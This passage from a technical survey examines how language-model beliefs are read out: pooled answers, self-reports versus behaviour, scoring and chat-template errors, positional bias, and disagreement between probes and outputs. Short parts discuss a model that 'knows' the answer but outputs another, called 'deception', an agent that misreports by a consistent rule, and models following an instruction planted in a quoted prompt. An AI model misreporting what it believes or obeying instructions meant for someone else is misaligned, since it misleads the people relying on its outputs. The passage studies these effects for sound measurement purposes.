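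| Bet | 4 | Accept or refuse, say, a bet that wins two points or loses one |

The last three kinds have the same threshold. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when $2p > 1 - p$, or when the probability $p$ of winning is above one third. The same threshold applies when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that acts on a single degree of belief should therefore make the same choice under all three descriptions.

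For every case, the method assumes one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. The probability of acting in response to prompt $j$ is then

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \, \text{logit}(z), \quad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. The value of $\alpha_j$ sets how readily the model acts on that prompt, and $\beta_j$ sets how closely its choice depends on the belief. The stated probability varies randomly around $z$. The researchers fitted these values on about two thirds of the cases. On cases kept aside for testing, they inferred $z$ from some of the answers and predicted the others.

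This procedure avoids most of the circularity because it can fail. If a model's answers did not fit together, no single number could accurately predict the missing ones.

For highly capable models, the method correctly ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of held-out answers, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was much lower for weaker models. Neither adding a second hidden number nor replacing the formula with a more flexible curve detectably improved the predictions. When the fitting left out a kind of decision prompt or an area, the predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got clearly worse for weaker ones.

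Smolin and Wilder then asked how much of this predictive performance a tester could get from the stated probability alone. They divided its performance above chance by that of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 87% correctly, where chance is 50%, the share would be 0.37 divided by 0.40, or 92.5%. The share was over 90% for the best models and much lower for weak ones. The pooled belief was also a worse guide to what the weak models did.

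This result is useful for anyone with a limited budget, because one question to a strong model gives nearly as much information as sixteen. But all 16 outputs were text, so the study did not test how well a stated probability predicts option probabilities or a probe's score. A later study could add those two readouts to the 16 and see which output best predicts the rest. The researchers also used the stated probability to set the scale of $z$, so the average agreement between the two is not a finding.

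The study kept only cases where all 16 answers were readable. These were all of the Werewolf cases for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models, and 63.0% of them for Llama 3.1 70B. If models give more unreadable answers on cases that confuse them, this filter makes the weaker models look more coherent than they are.

### Contradictions that leave a belief intact

Pooling answers changes how one should interpret some failures of consistency. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% and then refuses a bet on it that wins two points or loses one fails a simple consistency test. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another description. These models still made the choice steadily more often as $z$ rose, but their threshold was in a different place. The strongest models showed little of this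 effect. The researchers conclude that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. They also note that the reluctance to bet might reflect a dislike of risk.

Models can also appear inconsistent because their reasoning varies randomly between attempts. The researchers gave Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, had each write five separate pieces of reasoning about it, and collected several stated probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came before. An answer was generally easier to predict from others that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning, though those also helped somewhat.

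A tester who asks a reasoning model reworded versions of a question, each in a new conversation, may record a contradiction even if each conversation was internally coherent. The tester has to decide whether a belief belongs to the model's weights or to a single run of the model, which Smolin and Wilder leave open.

### When two readouts answer different questions

Inferring belief from many outputs assumes that they all reflect the same state. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a case where this is doubtful. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, such as giving advice on limiting a child's tablet use. A language model labelled the transcripts on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as whether the tested model asked the user questions and how it presented a correction. They counted the most common label on each aspect as the tested model's habit.

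The researchers then tried to get the same information without running the tasks. They asked 14 of the models to pick the description that fitted their typical behaviour from a shuffled list, ten times for each aspect. For four open models, they also used length-normalised full-answer scoring, in which they asked the question without any options and computed how likely the model was to continue with each description.

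| Readout | Models | Match with the most common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each description | 4 open models | 28.3% |
| Multiple-choice self-report | the same 4 | 45.7% |
| Multiple-choice self-report | all 14 | 50.9% |
| Random choice | all 14 | 33.3% |

The likelihoods matched no better than random choice. They also depended heavily on the length correction, since summed and length-normalised scores picked the same description on only 30.4% of aspects. With descriptions this long, much of the score probably reflects the wording, as in the earlier examples of competition between phrases.

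Another measure compares whole distributions of labels instead of the most common one. On this measure, the likelihoods came closer to observed behaviour than the self-reports did, at 0.492 against 0.434. The researchers attribute this partly to the likelihoods being less concentrated on one label. The measure favours spreading probability across labels, and random choice scores 0.581, averaged over the 14 models, which is better than either readout.

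The low match between self-reports and behaviour is weak evidence about which readout comes closest to a belief, because a person can also be sincerely wrong about their own habits. The self-reports hardly distinguished the models from each other. A model's self-report matched its own behaviour on 50.9% of aspects and the behaviour of the other 13 models on 48.7%. The models chose "explicitly admits a mistake" in 96.4% of their answers, but admitted one in only 22.9% of the cases where the label could apply. Self-reports therefore seem to reflect a general picture of how an assistant behaves, while behaviour reflects what the model does, so a single number combining them would describe neither.

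### A target that keeps changing

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a model sticks to a choice it hasn't written down. The model secretly picks one of ten numbers and answers another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers ask the model which number it picked, but only in a copy of the conversation, so the original continues without that question. They record how often the named number changes from turn to turn. Separately, a language model judge checks each conversation for contradictions.

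| Model | Turns at which the named target changed | Conversations with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 54.3% | 28.6% |

The last column reports the score as a rate of violations, as in the paper's table and discussion, although the paper's formula defines it the opposite way.

GPT-4o changed its target on more than four turns in ten, yet the judge found no contradiction in its conversations. This can happen because several numbers can fit the same answers. If the model has answered "no" to "Is it above 50?", it can name 12 on one turn and 35 on the next, and its answer is true of both. Seed-1.6 changed its target less often but contradicted itself more. Ranking the two models by their conversations alone therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by how consistently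 they name the same target when asked.

Training also improved each measure with little effect on the other. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities over the ten numbers steady, the rate of change fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but all its conversations still contained contradictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogues without contradictions reduced the share of conversations with contradictions to 14.3%, but the rate of change was still 31.6%.

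The study used small games and models that are now old, and the researchers concede that asking for an index may not reflect how a model represents its choice. The simplest explanation is that these models never settled on a number and instead gave one that seemed to fit the conversation each time they were asked. In the kidney and Werewolf cases, the prompt contained the same evidence every time, so a model could work out a similar estimate for each question. The sixteen-answer method may therefore depend on evidence that stays in the prompt, and may not work for states that a model has to hold without writing them down.

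### A policy, a persona or a belief

Even where a single number predicts a model's behaviour well, a sceptic can deny that the number is a belief. A simple risk calculator that turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability, and recommends a test above a set threshold, would pass the sixteen-answer test almost perfectly. The hidden number would describe a policy, meaning a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and few people would say the calculator believes anything. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still refuse to call them evidence of belief.

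A model's behaviour can also be stable without a belief to explain it. In *AgentHabit*, Song and colleagues built profiles from habits such as searching the web or using emoji, and these profiles identified the right model 80% of the time from a tenth of the tasks. A habit like using emoji in every reply isn't true or false, so it can't be a belief.

A persona is a harder case, because it comes with claims that are true or false. A model that answers throughout as a convinced flat-earther will state a high probability that the Earth is flat, accept bets on it and choose routes accordingly. Its answers would yield a coherent probability that guides its choices, but that probability would describe the character rather than the model. An agent that misreports by a consistent rule poses the same problem. More outputs of the same kind don't help, because the persona or rule shapes all of them.

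An interpretationist can reply that this demands too much. We attribute beliefs to people on the same sort of evidence, and if a model acted as a flat-earther in every situation, it would be hard to say what else it really believed. The reply works for a persona the model never drops, but it is weaker for one that depends on a sentence in the prompt, because the model would answer differently without that sentence.

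Smolin and Wilder rule out the crudest policies, because their prompts vary the payoffs while the facts of the case stay the same, and a model with one fixed rule for acting would not adjust. The obvious next step is to vary the character the model plays and the person who seems to be asking, and check whether the inferred number stays the same. A researcher with access to the weights could also look for an internal state that tracks the number and alter it, which would apply Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition in its original form. If altering that state changed both the statements and the bets, and the state stayed the same under different personas, the sceptic's case would be much weaker.

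## How chat templates and scoring formats change the result

When option probabilities give a poor or unstable score, the model may have no settled answer, or the software may have read the probabilities at a point where the model was about to write something else. Option scoring returns a number in both cases, so a tester can't tell from the score alone which explanation applies. In 2026, several groups tried to separate the two explanations by testing the same model on the same questions and changing only the end of the prompt, the scored position or the format of the options. They traced some very bad scores to reading errors, but some inconsistency remained after they fixed those errors.

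### What comes first in the reply

First-token scoring reads the token right after the chat template, and that token may not be an answer letter. The model may open with "Sure" or "Answer:", and a reasoning model usually starts with a marker that opens its reasoning. If the template ends without a space or a line break, the model may write the missing character first. If the prompt contains two instructions, the model may follow the one the tester did not intend for it.

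Rescaling the option probabilities to add up to 1 hides all of these cases. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, and another gives them 0.00006 and 0.00003. After rescaling, both models appear to give A 67% and B 33%, although only the first was likely to answer with a letter.

Recent studies still read models this way. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), which tests whether models recover from false statements earlier in a conversation, tells the model to return only a letter and reads the letter probabilities immediately after the chat template. It rescales these probabilities to sum to 1 before computing entropy, so the result doesn't depend on whether the letters originally held 90% of the total probability or a millionth of it.

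Some scoring rules can make a model look perfectly consistent when they fail to read its answers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated answers to value surveys, requests the twenty most probable first tokens and keeps only the option letters among them. If it finds no usable letter, it gives every option the same probability. Under this rule, a model that opened every reply with a preamble would look completely undecided under every rewording, and therefore perfectly consistent.

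A study can guard against this by reporting the model's confidence in its chosen letter both as a raw probability and as a probability rescaled over the letters. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines both measures. Dividing the raw value by the rescaled one gives the option mass, or at least the part on letters that the interface returns.

### A model that answers the wrong question

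The most detailed study of such an error is *Scoring the Wrong Question*. In it, a model condensed a passage into a note of at most 32 words. A reader, played by the same model, saw only the note and answered a multiple-choice question about the passage. The model also had to forecast how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The forecasting prompt quoted the whole question, including its closing instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, but the software compared the probabilities of the five numbers at the start of the reply.

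For one such prompt, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1. The first tokens of the five numbers had a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², nearly all of it on "5", the start of "50". Rescaling turns this into a forecast of 50 with 98% confidence. When Guo and colleagues let the model write, it first answered the quoted question with "A" and then, on a new line, gave its forecast, "50".

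In 118 of 120 trials with Qwen3-4B, the most probable first token was an answer letter. The median option mass across the 120 trials was 1.42 × 10⁻¹⁵. Half of the notes stated the correct letter, so the model could have copied it. But an answer letter was also the most probable first token in 58 of the 60 trials in which the note described an unrelated passage.

Seven models then received 64 forecasting prompts each, with one fixed note. The stem in the last column, "Out of 100 such readers, about", was placed at the start of the model's reply.

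| Model | Median option mass | Replies that start with an answer letter | Median option mass with the stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 98% | 0.999 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 95% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | above 0.999 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.0006 | 98% | 0.933 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 0.991 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.532 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.39 | 72% | 0.888 |

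To find the cause, Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted instruction and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The three Qwen3 models no longer started any reply with a letter. On Mistral, the share of replies starting with a letter fell from 47% to 2%. On Phi-3, it fell only to 50%, then reached zero when the researchers also removed the lettered choices.

The researchers also replaced the instruction with "Translate the passage into French." According to a language model acting as judge, six of the seven models then produced a translation in 22% to 97% of their replies. The models were often following an instruction addressed to someone else. The researchers tried adding a sentence saying that the letter instruction was for the readers, but this did not help much, and the median option mass stayed below one half for all eight models tested.

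The answer stem worked better, raising the median option mass from below one half to above it on all nine models that received this prompt. It also improved the forecasts, as measured against the reader's actual answers on 240 passages. Averaged over the three Qwen3 models, the AUC rose from 0.4929, no better than guessing, to 0.6152, a gain of 0.12 with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.20. On Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.5231 to 0.6044. The model, the five options and the rescaling were the same with and without the stem, so the improvement came from moving the scored position.

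The repaired forecast was still weak. Its average squared error on the Qwen3 models was 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Deleting the quoted instruction also brought the option mass on the Qwen3 models close to 1, but over four models its AUC was 0.05 lower than the stem's. A high option mass shows that the model is about to choose one of the options, but not that the choice is informative.

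Qwen3-8B's forecasts differed widely across three ways of reading them. Without the stem, option scoring chose 10 for 236 of the 240 passages. When the model wrote freely, it gave 50 for 221 of them. With the stem, its forecasts spread across the five numbers and agreed with the unstemmed ones on only 9.2% of passages. Choosing a readout for stability alone would favor the one that returned 10 almost every time, although its AUC was 0.486.

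Letting the models write their forecasts freely did not solve the problem either. Across the four models, the written forecasts had an AUC of 0.536, well below that of the stemmed forecasts, because each Qwen3 model wrote nearly the same number for most passages.

### A confidence score that ran backwards

P(True) is especially prone to this error because its prompt has to quote the question the model has already answered. lm-polygraph, an open-source library for estimating a model's uncertainty, includes a version of P(True). For an exam question, the library's prompt repeats the question, including the instruction to reply with a letter, adds the model's answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The library then reads the probability that the reply starts with "True".

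Guo and colleagues ran the library on 500 MMLU questions with reasoning switched off. One of the letters A to D was the most probable first token on 387 questions for Qwen3-4B, 496 for the 8-billion-parameter model and all 500 for the 14-billion-parameter model. In many of these cases the letter was C or D, which means neither true nor false in this prompt, because the model was answering the exam question again. On 500 TriviaQA questions, which have no lettered options, the models nearly always started with the label "(A" or "(B". This was a proper answer, but the library checked for the word "True".

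The next table gives the AUC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, averaged over the three Qwen3 models.

| What the software reads | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| The same, after deleting the quoted instruction | 0.587 | 0.731 |
| "(A" against "(B" at the same position | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| "True" against "False" at the same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
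| A against B after the stem "The possible answer is (" | 0.632 | 0.868 |

On TriviaQA, the last two readouts also did better than all fourteen of the library's default measures that work from a single answer.

Guo and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the library's score into two factors:

$$P(\text{True}) = M \cdot R, \quad M = P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False}), \quad R = \frac{P(\text{True})}{M}$$

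$R$ is the model's judgement about the answer. $M$ is the probability that it writes either "True" or "False", so it falls when the model is more likely to write something else. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B favoured an answer letter more strongly when its answer was right, which left less probability for "True" and "False". The library's score therefore tended to be lower for right answers than for wrong ones (AUC 0.423), although $R$ alone had an AUC of 0.674. On TriviaQA, the library's score for the same model had an AUC of 0.185, meaning that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Dividing the score by $M$ raised the AUC to 0.859.

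Rescaling hid the error in the forecasting test but repaired the error here, even though "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. A tiny option mass is therefore a warning, but it doesn't prove that a score is worthless. In another of the group's tests, Qwen3-4B answered reading questions by letter. The option mass was below 10⁻¹¹ when the software looked for the letter with a space in front, and almost 1 when it looked for the letter alone. Both versions picked the same option on 96% of questions. The only way to know whether a low-mass score is still informative is to test it on questions with known answers.

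The stemmed score is not always better. On MMLU with Llama 3 8B, the library's original score had an AUC of 0.659 and the stemmed score had 0.597, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same confusion can affect written verdicts. OpenCompass, a toolkit for testing language models, includes a configuration in which one model grades another's answers by writing A for correct or B for incorrect. The grading prompt quotes the exam question and gives the letter of its right answer. Guo and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the grader and reordered the answer options in 500 cases. The grader gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the right answer had the same letter as the wrong verdict, but only once when the right answer was C or D. Every reply in the toolkit's standard order was a valid verdict, so a check for unreadable answers would have found nothing.

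### Missing spaces and shared tokens

In the table of seven models, Falcon never began with an answer letter, and its option mass was close to zero. The templates of Falcon and Mistral end without a space or a line break, so the software was scoring the models' formatting. Falcon's most probable next token was always a space or a line break. When the researchers added a space to the end of the prompt, Falcon's most probable next token was the first token of a permitted number on 63 of 64 prompts, and Mistral's was a digit on 63 of 64.

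A tester might instead add the space to each option, but this can create a new fault. G-Eval, a method for grading summaries, has a model score them from 1 to 5. Putting a space before each number raised the option mass on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.99. But the model's tokeniser treats that space as a separate token, so all five options started with the same token, and first-token scoring gave every summary the same score. A consistency test would therefore have found no change under any rewording.

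### One exam at 21% or 77%

Such errors can determine a study's main result. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, in four ways on the same 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat template, written reply, no worked examples | 77.20% |
| Chat template, written reply, five worked examples | 75.20% |
| Plain text without a template, option probabilities, five worked examples | 75.80% |
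| Chat template, letter probabilities at the first position of the reply | 21.10% |

The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Verma attributes this to the template, which did not reliably put the letter first, where the method scored it. The plain-text result supports this explanation, because option probabilities gave an ordinary score without the template.

A record of what the model would have written first would strengthen the explanation. It may have been the marker that opens a reasoning block. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, with reasoning left on, began with this marker on all 64 questions they checked. If Verma's run also left reasoning on, first-position scoring compared four letters at a point where the model would probably have written the marker instead.

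The size of the gap depends on the model. When Verma repeated the test on other models, written replies and first-position scoring differed by 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction, and a set-up that works for one family of models may fail for another. Verma did not isolate why the gaps differ. These are single runs by one author, so they are better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

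The same book shows that written replies also have a scoring position, which is the point where the software stops the model. Qwen3-8B got 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems right when the software allowed 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024. The score at 8 tokens was low because the software stopped the model before it reached the answer, not because the model lacked the knowledge.

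The order of worked examples can also change the result. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% when Verma put the same five examples in five different orders. A stem or a longer limit would not obviously remove this effect, so it may be a real instability of the model.

### Options with and without letters

Lettered scoring uses the multiple-choice format, and unlettered scoring uses the cloze format, which shows the model no options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied both to eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It used plain text, so its results show the effect of listing the options without a chat template.

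Some of these models choose mostly by position. HaluEval asks a model to choose between a right answer and an invented one, and its published version always puts the right answer first. SmolLM2 135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in reverse, because it picked the first option nearly every time. Its score without letters was 47.6%, close to guessing. TinyLlama favored the second option, scoring 18.8% in the published order and 80.2% in reverse. Averaged over models and question sets, a model kept its answer after a reversal in only 45% of cases.

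On easy science questions, four of the eight models scored higher with lettered scoring than with unlettered scoring, while three fell to the level of guessing. Qian and colleagues found a related pattern in base models, where unlettered scoring gave the more useful signal at 2 billion parameters and lettered scoring became more competitive in larger models. A small model can fail a lettered test because it can't connect a letter with the text beside it, and such a failure is weak evidence about its knowledge of the subject.

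Abbas and colleagues mainly studied the effects of compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. For SmolLM2 1.7B on HaluEval, the results depended on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy after compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Unlettered, average log-probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Unlettered, summed log-probability | +0.8 points (could be chance) |
| Lettered, published order | −13.6 points |
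| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

A third scoring rule that doesn't use answer letters applies Holtzman and colleagues' correction for competing wordings. Ten changes in accuracy were statistically significant when the researchers averaged scores over tokens, but only one was also significant, in the same direction, under both the summed and the corrected scores.

The changes measured with lettered and unlettered scoring had a correlation of 0.10, much lower than noise alone would suggest. Abbas and colleagues estimated the noise by splitting each question set into random halves and correlating the changes measured on the two halves. This reliability was 0.70 for unlettered scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. If both formats measured the same change, their correlation could reach about √(0.70 × 0.84), or 0.77.

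Preference for a position explains part of the disagreement, since compression changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option. But when the researchers placed every option once at each letter and averaged the results, the correlation was still only 0.13. In these models, the lettered and unlettered scores seem to measure different things, and neither can serve as a check on the other. The study covers only very small models, so the researchers can't say whether the gap is smaller in larger models.

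### How often answers change and where they go

Tests of option order tend to report one of two numbers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the order does. A bias score measures how unevenly the answers fall on the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, prove that a common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares, is a product:

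$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The positional skew is the same standard deviation, computed only for the questions on which the answer changes. The proof requires every option to appear equally often at every letter. If a model then picks the same option every time, its answers fall once on each letter and can't make the shares uneven. All the unevenness therefore comes from the questions on which its answer changes.

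In an invented example with four options, one model changes its answer on 40% of questions, and 40% of those answers are A, with 20% on each of the other letters. A second model changes its answer on only 10% of questions, but 85% of those answers are A, with 5% on each of the other letters. Both models give A 31% of the time overall and have a bias score of 0.035, even though the first changes its answer four times as often and the second favors A much more strongly when its answer changes.

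Across 41 open models and 12 sets of questions, all read by first-token scoring, dividing out a model's preference for certain letters reduced the skew toward those letters but hardly changed the flip rate. Multiplying each option's probability under one order by its probability under the reverse order removed about a third of the flips. On some of those questions the models settled on a wrong answer, so part of the gain in consistency came from repeating the same mistake.

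### Consistency that the scoring rule guarantees

A prompt without a lettered list of options has nothing to reorder, so even a model with no knowledge would have a flip rate of zero. The same is true of any method of reading answers that hides the options from the model.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, had four models answer without seeing the options, then used software to match each answer to the closest option. Reordering the options could not change the answer, so the flip rate was zero by design, but accuracy fell sharply. In another method, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others. Order could not matter here either, but about a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's results on MMLU depended on how the software broke ties. The method also did badly on questions with an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense alone.

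Combining the orders of the options can have the same effect. Two options have only two possible orders, and multiplying each option's probabilities across both gives the same product whichever order comes first, so the flip rate must be zero.

Rescaled option probabilities always add up to 1, so they can look coherent when they are not. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the same two numbers when asked whether Canberra is not the capital. Each pair adds up to 1, but the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to 1.6, which shows only when the two prompts are compared.

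The sum also doesn't show whether the numbers are degrees of belief. In the earlier example, a five-token answer had probability 0.03 and a one-token answer had probability 0.2. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the longer answer 13%, or 71% if they are normalised for length first. A reader who sees only one of these results can't tell how much the normalisation contributed.

Accuracy also limits inconsistency, because a model that changes its answer to a question must be wrong at least once. If a model is right 90% of the time on four-option questions, averaged over all four rotations of the options, it can change its answer on at most 40% of them. A low flip rate on easy questions therefore partly reflects how easy they are.

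### Telling a reading error from an inconsistency

Guo and colleagues recommend most of the following checks, which require access to the model's probabilities. The last one comes from the compression study.

| Check | Result that points to a reading error |
|---|---|
| Add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens at the scored position | The median option mass is below one half |
| Look at the most probable next token, whatever it is | It is not one of the options |
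| Let the model write on from the scored position | It answers another question or writes a preamble first |
| Split the options into tokens as continuations of the actual prompt | Two options start with the same token |
| Look at the last characters of the prompt | A space or line break is missing |
| Add an answer stem and repeat all of the above | The option mass rises and the answers change |
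| Run the same prompts again in different batches | Answers change although no prompt did |

Checking the effect of batching matters mainly for compressed models. Software processes prompts in batches, and Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging these batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers of models compressed to 8 bits, compared with at most 0.6% before compression. If rewording prompts changes 5% of such a model's answers, batching may account for all of the changes.

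The threshold of one half is a convention, and the examples of P(True) and the spaced letters show that a score below it can still be useful. If the checks find a problem, the tester should fix the readout and repeat the consistency test, including a few questions with known answers. If a contradiction disappears after the fix, the readout caused it.

Some contradictions remain even when no scored position is involved. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and read the models' written answers. The answer changed on 20.3% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for reasoning first reduced GPT-4.1 mini's rate by about 7 percentage points. Llama's rate hardly changed and stayed above half, but its accuracy became almost the same whichever letter the right answer had.

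Much of this instability seems to come from questions where the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. In Ok and colleagues' data, the gap between those probabilities predicted which questions would flip, with a median AUC of 0.85. The pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just reflect that models flip more on hard questions. The researchers have not shown that uncertainty inside the model causes the flips. But the options hold nearly all the probability at the answer position, so a near tie between two of them is what we would expect if the model were uncertain.

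## Why probes and outputs disagree

A probe can label a statement false while the model, asked directly, answers that it is true. Some researchers conclude that the model contains the right information but outputs a wrong answer. If so, a consistency test based on answers underrates the model, and the probe is the better guide to its beliefs. But the probe may score better because it was trained on labelled examples, or it may track something other than truth.

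### Three kinds of disagreement

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, classified these disagreements by how confident each readout was. The two base models they studied, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, are now outdated, but the classification is still useful.

The questions came from three sets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions based on search engine queries. SciQ contains science exam questions, which the researchers cut down to the right answer and one wrong one. CREAK contains true and false factual claims written by paid contributors. For option scoring, the researchers compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", or of the two answers in SciQ. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state, using each set's training questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

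| Questions | Model | Option scoring | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe scored higher in every comparison, by less than a point for GPT-J on BoolQ and by more than 20 points on CREAK. Liu and colleagues distinguished three ways this can happen.

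| Kind of disagreement | Option probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Uncertain |
| Confident contradiction | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | More accurate on some questions | More accurate on others |

Only the confident contradiction fits the idea of a model that has the right answer but gives a different one. Liu and colleagues follow earlier papers in calling it "deception", but they do not claim that the models intended anything.

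Confident contradictions between the probe and option scoring were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where option scoring was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. They were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In an invented example, option scoring gives "true" a probability of 0.95 on 100 questions and is right on 50 of them. The probe gives its answers to the same questions a probability of about 0.55 and is right on 55. The probe is more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model had a settled, correct belief on any question. It better reflects the model's uncertainty. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three sets, while its option probabilities were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

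Heterogeneity explains why combining the readouts can help. The researchers computed

$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{output}}$$

and chose the weight $\lambda$ on 500 separate questions. If the probe gives the right answer 0.45 and option scoring gives it 0.95, equal weights produce 0.70, which corrects the probe's mistake. The combination beat the probe in four of the six cases. If the probe had simply read everything the model knew and the output were a degraded copy, adding the output should not have helped.

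Another weakness of the CREAK result is that option scoring was right about half the time, as if the models were guessing, and the researchers used a single prompt template for each experiment. They thought better prompts would probably change this result substantially.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A labelled probe is trained on many questions and correct answers from the same source as the test set, while a model that is simply asked a question gets none of these examples. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-and-answer pairs and compared its answers with those of the probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

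This control matters because a linear probe is unlikely to learn many new facts from the labels that help with unseen questions, but it can easily learn patterns specific to the test, such as how often "true" is the right answer or how much a claim has to stand out before it is labeled false. A probe that has learned these patterns can answer more accurately than the model does when asked directly, even if the model's hidden state contains nothing that its output probabilities lack.

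The control is imperfect because fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so it can improve the information in the hidden states as well as the way the model answers. It still shows that when a probe trained with labels outperforms a question asked without them, that is poor evidence of hidden knowledge, though the model may have had such knowledge.

A few labelled examples can close most of the accuracy gap between a model's answers and a probe. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model answered "YES" to every question and scored 50%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 89.8% for the probe. This recovered about four fifths of the probe's lead without any access to hidden states. The examples centred the difference between the model's "YES" and "NO" scores on zero and largely kept the questions in the same order (a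 rank correlation of 0.79).

Villuri and colleagues also examined the more common design, in which a model writes free answers and a probe predicts which of them are right. A classifier that used ten features of the visible answer text did as well as the hidden-state probes, or better, when the researchers tested both on new material. Labels generated by rough rules also created an apparent signal in the hidden states that passed the usual checks. In such studies, a probe's success may show only that right and wrong answers differ in their visible text.

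When a model writes the wrong total for two numbers and a probe on its hidden states gives the right one, the probe may have found the total in the hidden state, or it may have learned in training to extract the two numbers and add them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the two numbers almost perfectly from early layers, so a probe that could add should have given the total there too. The paper concludes that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the total, which is a weaker claim than that the model knows the answer. On this account, the probe learns in training to refine that information, and the model may fail to decode it in its output.

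### Where conversational models disagree with their probes

The gap persists in instruction-tuned models, but its size depends heavily on the test. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows the model's own accuracy and how many points the first probe added.

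| Question set | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, age (social stereotypes) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

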